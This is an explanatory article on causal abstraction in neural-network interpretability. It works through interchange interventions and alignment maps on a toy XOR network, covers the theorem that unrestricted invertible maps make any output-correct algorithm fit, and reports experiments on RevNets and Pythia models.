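# Causal abstraction relative to a class of maps: is it vacuous, or does it move the content of interpretability claims?

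## What a causal abstraction claim says about a network

Causal abstraction is a mathematical account of when a simple causal description of a system faithfully simplifies a more detailed one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks, use it to argue that a network reaches its answers by a particular algorithm that a person can follow. A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. An algorithm has a few variables with meanings, such as "the first two objects are the same". Activations are not labeled with such meanings, so anyone who claims that the network implements the algorithm has to supply a translation between the two. An abstraction claim is the claim that a network implements a given algorithm under some such translation.

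*Scaling interpretability with LLMs* gives a typical example. The language model Alpaca has to determine whether a price lies between two bounds, and the claim is that it does so using two internal true-or-false variables, one for each bound.

Researchers disagree about which translations should count. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any invertible translation is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm that computes the right outputs fits every network that solves the task. Whether this result makes abstraction claims vacuous depends on what those claims mean.

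### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that fixes its value from the values of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not), and how well the meat cooks equals the flame times the meat's position (1 if on the grill, 0 if not). With the gas at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done.

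An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding that variable's own rule and leaving all the others in place. Suppose someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, so that the flame is at 1 whatever the gas level. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because the flame doesn't affect the gas. A causal model therefore covers cases that never arise in ordinary use, and two models can agree on every ordinary case while disagreeing about interventions.

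Algorithms and neural networks both fit this mould. In a network the variables are the activations, and the weights supply the rules. The following network is about as small as one can be. Its inputs are two bits, a and b. Its hidden layer copies them, so h = (a, b), with h1 = a and h2 = b. Its output is 1 when exactly one of h1 and h2 exceeds ½, and 0 otherwise. The task it solves is "exclusive or", or XOR: the answer is 1 when the two bits differ. Here are three algorithms for the same task, each with one internal variable v:

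- Copy-left stores v = a and outputs v XOR b.
- Copy-right stores v = b and outputs a XOR v.
- And-first stores v = a AND b and outputs (a OR b) AND NOT v.

All three give the right answer on all four inputs, so we cannot distinguish them by checking their answers. The same problem arises in larger models. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on a logic puzzle whose answer is "(o1 and o2) or o3", where each o is a true-or-false comparison. The formula "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)" always gives the same answer. The model saw only inputs and answers in training, so the training did not specify how to compute the answer.

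Interventions can distinguish the two algorithms. If we force v to be 1 on the input (0, 1), copy-left outputs 1 XOR 1 = 0, while copy-right outputs 0 XOR 1 = 1. If we could force the network's counterpart of v to 1 in the same way, the network's output would be evidence for one algorithm over the other. But it is hard to say what that counterpart is and what number in the network amounts to "v = 1".

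### Interchange interventions

The usual answer to the second difficulty is to take the number from another run. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the system on a base input but sets one internal variable to the value it has on a source input. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a general method for neural networks on this operation in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, and they explain it with addition. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first adds the first two. If the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6), the algorithm with its first sum swapped gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The experimenter then runs the network on the base input, but overwrites the activations at the supposed location of that sum with those from the source run. If the network also gives 12, the hypothesis has passed one test.

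For the toy network, take copy-left and suppose that h1 is the counterpart of v. Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 0).

In the algorithm, the source gives v = 1, and running the base with v held at 1 gives 1 XOR 1 = 0. In the network, the source produces the hidden layer (1, 0) and the base produces (0, 1). Replacing the base's h1 with the source's changes the hidden layer to (1, 1). Both units exceed ½, so the output is 0, as copy-left predicts. Both inputs give 1 without the intervention, so the 0 cannot be copied from either run.

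The same holds for the other pairs. After any such swap, the hidden layer holds a from the source and b from the base, and the network outputs their XOR, as copy-left does. The network and the algorithm agree on all sixteen pairs of base and source, including those where the base and source are the same.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. Copy-left with h1 as the counterpart of v has an IIA of 100%. When base and source are always the same input, nothing changes in the swap, and IIA is just ordinary accuracy on the task. The toy network is small enough to score every algorithm against every choice of hidden units:

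| Algorithm | v is h1 | v is h2 | v is h1 and h2 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-left | 16 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Copy-right | 8 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| And-first | 9 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

Coin-flipping would get 8 of 16 right on average, so copy-left accounts for the network perfectly under one choice but does no better than chance under another. The and-first account never gets more than 11 right.

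And-first fails even though the value of a AND b is easy to find in the hidden layer, where it is 1 exactly when h1 + h2 exceeds 1½. A probe, meaning a small model trained to read some quantity off the activations, would find it every time. But the network's output rule treats h1 and h2 separately, and swapping either unit, or both, does not have the same effect as swapping a AND b. Geiger, Lu and colleagues preferred interventions to probes for this reason, and constructed a network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role.

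### Constructive and distributed abstraction

The table covers every way of tying v directly to hidden units. A successful tie of this sort is formally called a constructive abstraction. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, compared several definitions of abstraction between causal models and judged this one the cleanest. It sorts the detailed model's variables into groups that do not overlap, one for each variable of the simple model and one for whatever the simple model ignores. For each variable of the simple model, a function computes its value from the variables in its group. The simple model (here, the algorithm) is a constructive abstraction of the detailed one (the network) if intervening on the network and translating the result always gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the algorithm.

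In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) showed that every such grouping breaks down into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging values that the simple model does not distinguish. Copy-left in the toy network requires only the first and last. We drop h2, so that b passes straight from the input to the output rule, and then merge all values of h1 above ½ into "v = 1" and the rest into "v = 0".

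Trained networks rarely keep one variable in one set of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) works through a small example by hand. The network computes p AND q, and its two hidden units hold the inputs after a rotation of 20 degrees. It outputs "true" when the two units add up to more than 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives a hidden layer of roughly (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives roughly (0.60, 1.28). The obvious algorithm copies p and q into two variables and then combines them. Under that algorithm, moving p from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should change the answer to "true". But replacing the first hidden unit's value with its value from the (1, 1) run gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

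So the algorithm fails when tested neuron by neuron. But if we rotate the hidden layer back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is p and the second is q. If we swap the first coordinate there and rotate forward again, the hidden layer is (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, so the answer is "true". The network is the same in both tests, and the first failed because it divided the hidden layer along the wrong axes.

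Geiger, Wu and colleagues turned this into a general procedure, and Sutter and colleagues later gave it a tidy formal statement. An alignment map, written φ, is an invertible function that re-describes a layer's activations in new coordinates, as many as there were before. The experimenter assigns some of the new coordinates to the algorithm's variables and leaves the rest unassigned. To intervene on v, one computes φ(h) for the base and for the source, takes v's coordinates from the source and all others from the base, and applies the inverse of φ to get back to ordinary activations:

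h′ = φ⁻¹(v's coordinates of φ(h_source), the remaining coordinates of φ(h_base))

The later layers then run on h′ as usual. If the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network in its new coordinates, it is a distributed abstraction of the original network. Constructive abstraction is the special case where φ is the identity map. Because φ is invertible, the new description keeps every detail of the old one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore treat the two as equivalent descriptions of the same causal system.

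A bad map can also make a good hypothesis score badly. For example, we can rotate the toy network's hidden layer by 45 degrees, so that the first new coordinate is (h1 + h2)/√2 and the second is (h2 − h1)/√2, and assign copy-left's v to the first. With (0, 1) as base and (1, 1) as source, the swap produces the hidden layer (½, 1½). Only h2 exceeds ½, so the network outputs 1, where copy-left predicts 0. The score over all sixteen pairs falls to 8. The pattern (½, 1½) is also an intervention-only state, meaning that no input to this network produces it, so ordinary use never reveals how the network responds to it.

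A claim's class of maps is the set of alignment maps that a researcher accepts as evidence for it. Sutter and colleagues compare three classes. The narrowest contains only the identity. The next contains linear maps, limited here to those that rotate or reflect the activations by multiplying them by an orthogonal matrix. The widest contains every invertible function, however complicated, and its members are called unrestricted maps. Each class goes with an encoding assumption, which is an assumption about how networks store information. The identity suits networks that store each variable in its own neurons, and linear maps suit the linear representation hypothesis, under which variables occupy directions or flat subspaces of the activation space.

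### Finding a map and scoring it

One can find a good map by eye in the toy network, but not in a layer of several hundred units, which has too many possible groupings of neurons to try them all. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method of Geiger, Wu and colleagues, finds the map by training it. The experimenter first picks a layer and decides how many coordinates each of the algorithm's variables will get. Each training example consists of a base input, one or more source inputs, and the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. For each example, DAS makes the swap in the network under the current rotation, measures how far the network's output is from the algorithm's, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the difference. Training changes only the map, leaving the network's weights and the algorithm fixed.

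For copy-left in the toy network, the search would be over one number, the angle of rotation. Gradient descent would also need a softer threshold at ½, because a hard step gives it no slope to follow. The score is 8 of 16 at 45 degrees, and 16 of 16 at every angle less than 22.5 degrees from zero, because the swapped activations then stay on the correct side of ½. A perfect score therefore does not determine the map exactly, even among rotations.

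The method's first large success was on hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a small network on this task and tested whether it first computes separately whether each pair matches. With a trained rotation of the first layer, IIA reached 100%. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 60% for the same algorithm. Results like this made rotations the standard choice. DAS still needed a separate search over the number of coordinates, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns that number along with the rotation. Researchers were still using DAS in 2026. For example, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) used it to study how language models choose pronouns, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used it to study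 how Llama does arithmetic on cyclic concepts.

The strict definition of abstraction requires agreement under every intervention on the algorithm's variables, but experiments that measure IIA only swap in values that some input produces. Sutter and colleagues call the weaker relation that these experiments can establish "input-restricted". In the toy network, such an experiment sets h1 to 0 or 1 and never to 0.7.

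IIA also depends only on outputs, with no separate check that the coordinates assigned to v "mean" v. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues stipulate that the activations an input produces count as whatever value the algorithm's variable has on that input. Only a swap that gives the wrong output can show that this stipulation is wrong.

Intermediate scores are even harder to interpret. Li and colleagues tested the one-variable hypothesis that a certain place in GPT-2 holds the final answer to their logic puzzle, and got an IIA of about 78%. That figure is an average, and the failures followed a pattern. When "o1 and o2" is false, the answer is the same as o3, so anything that tracks o3 will pass for the answer, and the hypothesis held almost perfectly on those inputs. It broke down on swaps between those inputs and the rest.

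### The place of the map in the claim

"This network implements copy-left" is roughly short for the claim that there is an alignment map in a given class, and an assignment of its coordinates to v, under which interchange interventions on the network and on copy-left give the same outputs. Geiger, Wu and colleagues, who helped develop the method, wrote in 2023 that whether a network implements an algorithm is always relative to an alignment between them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) includes this dependence in the definition of implementation. It defines a system as implementing a computation if some re-description of the system, drawn from a suitable class, has that computation as a constructive abstraction. The definition does not specify which classes are suitable.

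For everyday purposes, the short form "this network implements this algorithm" leaves out little of importance, as long as everyone uses rotations and knows it. But whether it is true can depend on the class of maps. With the identity map alone, copy-left and copy-right both describe the toy network perfectly, but and-first does not. With a wide enough class, and-first would also describe it perfectly, without any change to the weights. The short form sounds like a fact about the network, such as how many layers it has, yet its truth can change while the network stays the same. What, then, does it say about the network?

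## Why unrestricted maps let every algorithm fit

If we allow any invertible map, then "this network implements this algorithm" says little more than that the network gets the right answers. This follows from Theorem 1 of Sutter and colleagues. Take any algorithm and any network that together satisfy five assumptions. There is then an alignment map under which every interchange intervention on the network gives the output the algorithm predicts, so that IIA is 100%. The assumptions are:

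- The inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ended.
- Every layer is injective, meaning that two different inputs never produce the same activations there.
- Every output is reachable from every layer. For each output, some activation pattern in the layer makes the later layers produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have a coordinate to itself, in layers that follow the algorithm's order, and every layer has at least one coordinate to spare.
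- The network solves the task.

None of these concerns how the network reaches its answers. The proof also gives a recipe for the map, which we can follow by hand for the small toy network from the previous section.

### The construction on the toy network

The toy network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two hidden units exceeds ½. Of the three algorithms, And-first, which stores v = a AND b, was the hardest to fit. It got at most 11 of the 16 pairs right.

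We number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, and have the map send the hidden layer that input i produces to the code ⟨i, i⟩. (The angle brackets distinguish codes from hidden layers, which are also pairs of numbers.) We assign the first coordinate to v and leave the second spare. Either coordinate alone identifies the input, so we can read v off the first. The value of v is 1 when that coordinate is 4, and 0 when it is 1, 2 or 3.

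With input i as the base and input j as the source, the swap replaces the first coordinate of ⟨i, i⟩ with j, giving ⟨j, i⟩. If i and j are the same, nothing changes and the network gives its usual correct answer. If they differ, no input has the code ⟨j, i⟩. There are 12 such codes, and so far nothing determines which hidden layers they stand for. To be invertible, the map only needs to give each code its own hidden layer.

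So for each new code, we work out what and-first outputs when the base is i and v comes from j, and pick an unused hidden layer on which the network gives the same output. The network outputs 1 on (5, 0), (6, 0), (7, 0) and so on, because only the first unit exceeds ½, and it outputs 0 on (5, 1), (6, 1), (7, 1) and so on. We number the new codes from 5 to 16 and send code k to (k, 0) if and-first outputs 1 and to (k, 1) if it outputs 0.

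For example, let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). The source gives v = 1, so and-first outputs 0. The code after the swap is ⟨4, 2⟩, which is number 10 on our list, so we send it to (10, 1). Both units exceed ½ there, and the network outputs 0 as required. The table lists all 12 choices, along with the outputs required for the other two algorithms.

| Base | Source | New code | And-first | Hidden layer chosen for and-first | Copy-left | Copy-right |
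|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | ⟨2, 1⟩ | 0 | (5, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | ⟨3, 1⟩ | 0 | (6, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | ⟨4, 1⟩ | 0 | (7, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | ⟨1, 2⟩ | 1 | (8, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | ⟨3, 2⟩ | 1 | (9, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | ⟨4, 2⟩ | 0 | (10, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | ⟨1, 3⟩ | 1 | (11, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | ⟨2, 3⟩ | 1 | (12, 0) | 0 | 0 |
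| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | ⟨4, 3⟩ | 0 | (13, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | ⟨1, 4⟩ | 1 | (14, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | ⟨2, 4⟩ | 1 | (15, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | ⟨3, 4⟩ | 1 | (16, 0) | 0 | 1 |

Under this map, and-first matches the network on all 16 pairs, including the four not in the table, where base and source are the same. The map could also be smooth instead of a jagged look-up table, because a smooth invertible deformation of the plane can carry any 16 points to any other 16.

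Copy-left and copy-right need different outputs in 8 of the 12 rows. They agree only where the source differs from the base in both bits. To turn a map for copy-left into one for copy-right, we change only the hidden layers in those 8 rows. For instance, code ⟨2, 1⟩ goes to (5, 1) for copy-left and to (5, 0) for copy-right. The network's weights stay the same, and so do the codes of the four hidden layers that inputs produce. The two maps differ only on hidden layers that never occur in ordinary use, which is one reason some researchers reject such maps.

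Under a rotation, the geometry of the hidden layer fixes where each swap lands, and we can prove that and-first doesn't fit. Suppose taking v from (1, 1) into the base (0, 0) lands on x. Then taking v from (0, 0) into the base (1, 1) must land on (1, 1) − x, the reflection of x through the center (½, ½). The network gives the same output at both points, because the reflection swaps "above ½" with "below ½" for both units. But and-first requires a 0 in the first case and a 1 in the second. (The only exceptions are rotations that put a unit at exactly ½, and for those and-first fails on another pair.) An unrestricted map can instead send the two codes to unrelated places, such as (7, 1) and (14, 0).

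With unrestricted maps, then, the network contributes very little to the result. It only has to supply one state that outputs 0 and another that outputs 1. The code ⟨j, i⟩ records which two inputs went into the swap, so whoever builds the map can look up the algorithm's answer and choose the state that outputs it.

We could fill in the 12 outputs in 2¹² = 4,096 ways, and each is what some algorithm for XOR predicts. The algorithm can store the input's number in v, and its last step can look up the output in a table with one entry for each combination of v and the input. Each of these algorithms has a map that gives it a perfect score, so a perfect score for one doesn't rule out any of the others.

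### From four inputs to infinitely many

The full proof goes layer by layer. In layers that hold none of the algorithm's variables, the map leaves the activations unchanged. In every other layer, Sutter and colleagues repeat the steps above and use counting arguments to show that there are always enough values for the map to use.

The first argument uses real numbers as codes for activation patterns. If the inputs are countable, so are the interchange interventions built from them and the activation patterns a layer takes on. The real numbers are uncountable, so there are enough of them to give every pattern a different number on every coordinate. After a swap, each variable's coordinate identifies the run it came from, and the spare coordinates identify the base. Together they determine the algorithm's output.

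The other argument shows that there is always an unused activation pattern for each new code. By assumption, each output has at least one pattern that leads to it. Suppose that on this pattern the network gives the output a probability of 0.6 and the runner-up 0.3. Networks are continuous, so a small change in the activations shifts the probabilities only slightly, and a total shift of less than 0.15 cannot change which output is on top. Every pattern in a small ball around the first one therefore leads to the same output. The ball contains uncountably many patterns and ordinary runs use only countably many, so uncountably many remain unused.

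Each layer's spare coordinates also preserve the values of the algorithm's earlier variables, so the construction still works when we intervene in several layers. The theorem covers swaps that take the values of different variables from different sources. It also covers nested swaps, in which a variable gets the value it would have in a run that itself contains a swap. Geiger and colleagues call these nested swaps recursive interchange interventions.

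### How much each assumption matters

The set of possible inputs is countable for language models, because there are countably many finite strings of text, and for digital images, because each pixel has finitely many values. It is uncountable for tasks whose inputs are arbitrary real numbers, such as the version of hierarchical equality that Sutter and colleagues use in their experiments. The proof then fails because it can no longer guarantee unused patterns. If ordinary inputs already produce every pattern that leads to a certain output, no unused pattern is left for the map to assign to a new code that must produce that output.

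On a real computer all these sets are finite, so the inputs are countable, but the number of codes is also limited. A 32-bit coordinate has about 4.3 billion possible values, so it can't give a different number to every English sentence, but it can easily do so for every input in an experiment's dataset.

Whether an unrestricted map can distinguish algorithms depends most on injectivity. Suppose we replace the toy network with one that solves XOR by storing the sum a + b in its first hidden unit, always keeping 0 in the second, and outputting 1 when the sum is 1. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) now have the same hidden layer, so they have the same code under every map. With (0, 0) as the base, copy-left should output 0 when v comes from (0, 1) and 1 when v comes from (1, 0). The network can't do both. Copy-left and copy-right each get at most 10 of 16 under any map. And-first can still get all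 16, because it depends only on how many bits are 1. If layers discarded information in this way, even a test with unrestricted maps could exclude some algorithms.

Transformers seem to discard almost no information about their inputs. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights is injective up to every layer with probability 1, provided that the weights come from a continuous distribution and we ignore rounding. If we fix two different activation patterns and all but one of the next layer's weights, the remaining weight would generally have to take one exact value to make the patterns identical, and a continuous random number has probability zero of doing so. Because there are only countably many pairs of patterns, the probability that any pair becomes identical is also zero.

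Training changes the weights, so this result might not hold for the networks people use. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) extends it to trained transformers with smooth activation functions. The weights for which two prompts collide form a set of zero volume, and gradient descent from random weights has zero probability of landing in that set after any finite number of steps. The extended result is also stronger because it applies to the last token's activations alone, not just to those of the whole layer.

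They then looked for collisions in real models. Among 100,000 prompts, which make about 5 billion pairs, they found none. In Llama-3.1-8B the closest two prompts were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They also took the ten prompts with the closest activations and extended each with every possible next token. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again they found no collisions.

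The exceptions are narrow. If two words in the vocabulary have exactly the same embedding (the list of numbers that stands for a word in the first layer), the network can't distinguish them. Coarse rounding can also cause collisions, where different prompts produce the same activations. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions in full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number in the deepest layers with activations rounded to 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found none when they rounded the weights to 4 bits and did not round the activations.

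The argument so far concerns activation patterns that prompts produce. If an algorithm has variables in several layers, the proof also needs the patterns produced by an earlier intervention to stay distinct in later layers. This condition is mild because there are uncountably many patterns available, and some of them will stay distinct unless the later layers send the whole region to a single point.

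Multilayer perceptrons, simpler networks that alternate weighted sums with a nonlinear function, have no such guarantee. They can give different inputs the same activations, especially when the nonlinear function sets all negative values to zero. Sutter and colleagues checked the perceptron from their hierarchical equality experiments on 1,280,000 random inputs, repeated the check ten times, and found no collisions. Some inputs did end up with very similar activations, though. In the third layer, the closest inputs that agreed on both equalities were about 0.0003 apart, and the closest that disagreed on at least one were about 0.015 apart. The activations still held details that the task doesn't need, but a map would need very fine resolution to use them.

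The third assumption, reachable outputs, often holds automatically. If an output is the right answer to some input, a network that solves the task reaches it from every layer when it runs on that input. The assumption only matters when an intervention requires an output that is never a right answer. Suppose a network doubles whole numbers, and an algorithm makes two copies of the number and adds them. The right answers are all even, but replacing one copy of 3 with a 4 should give 7. If no activation pattern leads to an odd output, no map can make this algorithm fit.

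Language models could have this problem because they choose among tens of thousands of tokens using activations with far fewer dimensions. The last layer scores each token by comparing the activations with that token's list of weights. If one token's weights lie in the middle of the others', some other token always scores higher. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) reports a search of 150 public models for tokens that can never score highest. Only 13 models had any, all of them translation models, and the tokens were rare and mostly noise. For the earlier layers, *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that the standard blocks of GPT-style transformers can produce every activation pattern from some input pattern, although plain perceptrons and attention layers on their own sometimes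 can't.

The fourth assumption, room for the algorithm, is easy to satisfy in large networks. A network with three hidden layers has no room for four variables that each depend on the one before, but language models have many layers with hundreds or thousands of coordinates each. In the toy network, the spare coordinate holds information about the base. If we gave both coordinates to v, each swap would replace the entire hidden layer, and the network would output the source's answer. With any map, copy-left would then score 8 of 16, while and-first would score 11.

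The theorem needs the last assumption, that the network solves the task, because no map can correct a wrong answer on an ordinary run. Applying a map and then its inverse returns the original activations, so when the base and source inputs are the same, the network's output doesn't change. "Any algorithm" in the theorem therefore means any algorithm that gives the same outputs as the network on every input.

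This protects only a small part of the score. Suppose we test an algorithm for AND on the toy network, which computes XOR. AND and XOR differ on three of the four inputs, so the algorithm fails on three of the same-input pairs. We can still choose the map so that the other 12 pairs match, for a score of 13 out of 16. With a thousand inputs, only one pair in a thousand would be a same-input pair, so an algorithm for the wrong task could match the network on almost every pair. This freedom in choosing the map also helps explain how trained maps can score well on networks that fail the task.

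### A map that exists and a map that training finds

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that gradient descent will find one or that a map trained on some inputs will work on others. To fill in our table, we had to know the algorithm's answer for every pair of inputs and the network's output on every hidden layer we picked. Sutter and colleagues call the construction "a form of extreme overfitting". The toy network takes 12 choices, but the number grows roughly with the square of the number of inputs, so a million inputs give about a trillion pairs. A trained map has a limited number of parameters and is trained on only some of the possible swaps, so it can fall well short of the perfect score that the theorem guarantees.

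The result also covers only input-restricted abstraction, but IIA measures nothing stronger, so this limit matters little to anyone who relies on IIA. The theorem doesn't apply to narrower classes of maps. For example, and-first fails under every rotation.

Geiger and colleagues propose a definition of implementation relative to a class of maps, and one class they mention is "all possible functions". With that class and the five assumptions, a network implements an algorithm whenever the two give the same outputs. Interventions were supposed to distinguish copy-left from copy-right where ordinary inputs could not, but with unrestricted maps they no longer do.

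## What trained maps achieve on real and random networks

To see whether such maps can be found in practice, Sutter and colleagues trained them on small networks and language models and tested them on new swaps. Many of the trained maps had near-perfect scores, even on networks that can't do the task, a case the theorem doesn't cover. For one algorithm, though, no trained map did much better than chance.

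They approximated unrestricted maps by training reversible networks (RevNets), which are neural networks with an exact inverse. Each layer of a RevNet splits the activations into two halves, x and y. It replaces x with x′ = x + F(y), and then replaces y with y′ = y + G(x′), where F and G are learned functions. Subtracting G(x′) from y′ recovers y, and subtracting F(y) from x′ then recovers x. The inverse exists whatever F and G are, so training can make them as complicated as their size allows. A RevNet with more layers, or with larger F and G, is a more flexible map.

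### Hierarchical equality, layer by layer

One of the tasks was hierarchical equality, the comparison of two pairs of objects. Each object was a list of four numbers. The network had three layers of 16 units and got more than 99% of the answers right. Sutter and colleagues tested three algorithms on it:

- "Both equality relations" stores whether the first pair matches and whether the second pair matches, and then compares the two.
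- "Left equality relation" stores only whether the first pair matches, and does everything else in its last step.
- "Identity of first argument" stores a copy of the first object, and leaves all the work to its last step.

For each algorithm and layer, they trained maps on 1,280,000 swaps and scored them on 10,000 new ones. Each pair of objects matched half the time, so a map whose swaps had no effect would score about 50%.

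The identity map generally did worst, even though a search picked the best neurons for it. Linear maps did better on the two equality algorithms, but their scores fell sharply in the third layer. Geiger and colleagues had found a similar decline, starting one layer earlier, in a network of the same size. The table gives Geiger and colleagues' scores for linear maps, measured on the training data with eight coordinates per variable, next to Sutter and colleagues' RevNet results.

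| Algorithm | Linear, layer 1 | Linear, layer 2 | Linear, layer 3 | RevNet, every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations | 100% | 57% | 50% | near 100% |
| Left equality relation | 90% | 56% | 50% | near 100% |
| Identity of first argument | 52% | 53% | 51% | about 50% |

The third layer still contains faint traces of which pairs matched, and a RevNet can use them where a rotation can't. The linear scores therefore seem to show that the network computes the two equalities early and then combines them, leaving only the final answer in later layers and no separate equality to swap. With RevNets, the equalities seem to be available everywhere. Both results are correct for their own class of maps.

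Nobody knows which algorithm an ordinary trained network uses, so we can't use these scores to judge which class of maps gives the right answer. Sutter and colleagues therefore also trained networks to use an algorithm of their choice. The task had three pairs of objects. With p, q and r standing for whether each pair matches, the answer was "(p and q) or (q and r)", which is always the same as "q and (p or r)". One algorithm stores the values of the two "and" terms in the first formula, and the other stores the values of q and of "p or r". They trained one network so that swapping certain neurons in its second layer had the effects expected under the first algorithm, and trained another the same way for the second. Then they froze both networks and tested both algorithms on each.

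In the second layer, identity and linear maps gave the built-in algorithm a perfect score on both networks. With the same maps, the rival algorithm scored about 75% on the first network and about 65% on the second. With RevNets, both algorithms scored perfectly or almost perfectly on both networks. Only the narrower maps could therefore be used to identify the built-in algorithm. The test favored these maps, however, because the experimenters had trained the networks to keep each variable in its own neurons, which is the encoding that the identity map assumes and linear maps allow.

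### Networks that cannot do the task

With the most complex RevNet, the algorithm "both equality relations" scored over 80% on the first layer of a network with random weights, in the best of five runs. Such a network has learned nothing, so it should not implement any algorithm for hierarchical equality. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually reached high scores too. On the task with three pairs, RevNets also often scored above 80% on random networks.

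The results for language models are more extreme. The task was indirect object identification. A typical input says that Juana and Kristi found a mango and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which stores whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Completed correctly, the example has the order Juana, Kristi, Kristi, Juana, which is ABBA. The algorithm answers with the first name, A, if the order is ABBA and with the second name, B, if it is ABAB. Only the first tokens of the two names count as possible answers, so guessing is right half the time.

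Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on the middle layer of four models from the Pythia suite, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They assigned half of the layer's coordinates to the variable and trained each map for two passes over a million swaps. Only the two larger models ever learn the task, but with RevNets the algorithm reached 100% IIA on all four at random initialization. It also fitted the two smaller models after training, though less well. They suggest that the activations of small models concentrate in a few directions late in training, which would make it harder for the map to extract the details it needs.

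They also followed the largest model through training. It begins to get answers right at around step 3,000. The map needed for a high score changed as follows:

| Map | IIA during training of the 410M model |
|---|---|
| RevNet with 8 layers | near 100% at every step, including random initialization |
| RevNet with 4 layers | high for most of training, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet with 1 or 2 layers | reaches 100% later in training |
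| Linear | close to 100% only in the fully trained model |

The dip at step 1,000 may occur because the model at that stage mostly predicts common words regardless of context, so its activations contain little information about the sentence.

The table also shows that the more the model learns about the task, the less the map needs to add, and that the linear map's score roughly follows the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument.

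The results mostly held across five versions of the 410M model, each trained from a different random seed. One version never learned the task, and no good map was found for another that had learned it. When the test sentences contained only names absent from the map's training data, the RevNet no longer succeeded on the random model but still scored perfectly on the trained one.

### How IIA can exceed the network's accuracy

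The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, because no map can correct a wrong answer on a plain run (one without a swap). How, then, can an algorithm score 100% on a model that often gives the wrong name?

The score leaves out plain runs. For "both equality relations", a third of the examples swapped the first equality, a third the second, and a third both. For the other two algorithms, every example also contained a swap. For the language models, we can infer the same from the scores, because including plain runs would have made 100% impossible. If a quarter of the test had been plain runs, a network that is right half the time could have scored at most 87.5%. Sutter and colleagues did include a quarter of plain runs when they trained networks to use a chosen algorithm, but there they were training the network, not the map.

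An abstraction claim also covers runs without interventions. By Sutter and colleagues' definition, an algorithm that solves the task is not an abstraction of a network that fails it, whatever its IIA. Anyone who reports accuracy alongside IIA, as they do, can therefore rule out random and incapable networks. But this check doesn't help with the two formulas above, because both networks solve the task and both algorithms give the right answers.

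The high scores on random networks are still informative, because they show how much of the agreement with the algorithm a map can produce by itself. Suppose the base is the sentence about Juana and Kristi, and a random model wrongly answers "Kristi". The source is a sentence about two other people, also in the order ABBA. In the algorithm, this swap replaces "ABBA" with "ABBA", so the prediction stays "Juana". To match it, the network has to switch from "Kristi" to "Juana", although the variable has kept its value. A model that guesses will need this correction in about half of such swaps. The corrections can't come from what the model has learned, since it has learned nothing.

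The right answers come from the map, which was trained to produce them. A random network gives different sentences different activations, so the names and their order can still be recovered from the activations. Some activation patterns also make the later layers output "Juana", and others "Kristi". A RevNet used as the map can learn to read the names and their order, work out the answer, and produce a pattern that makes the network output it. The map then solves the task itself, while the network stores the input and turns the pattern into a name.

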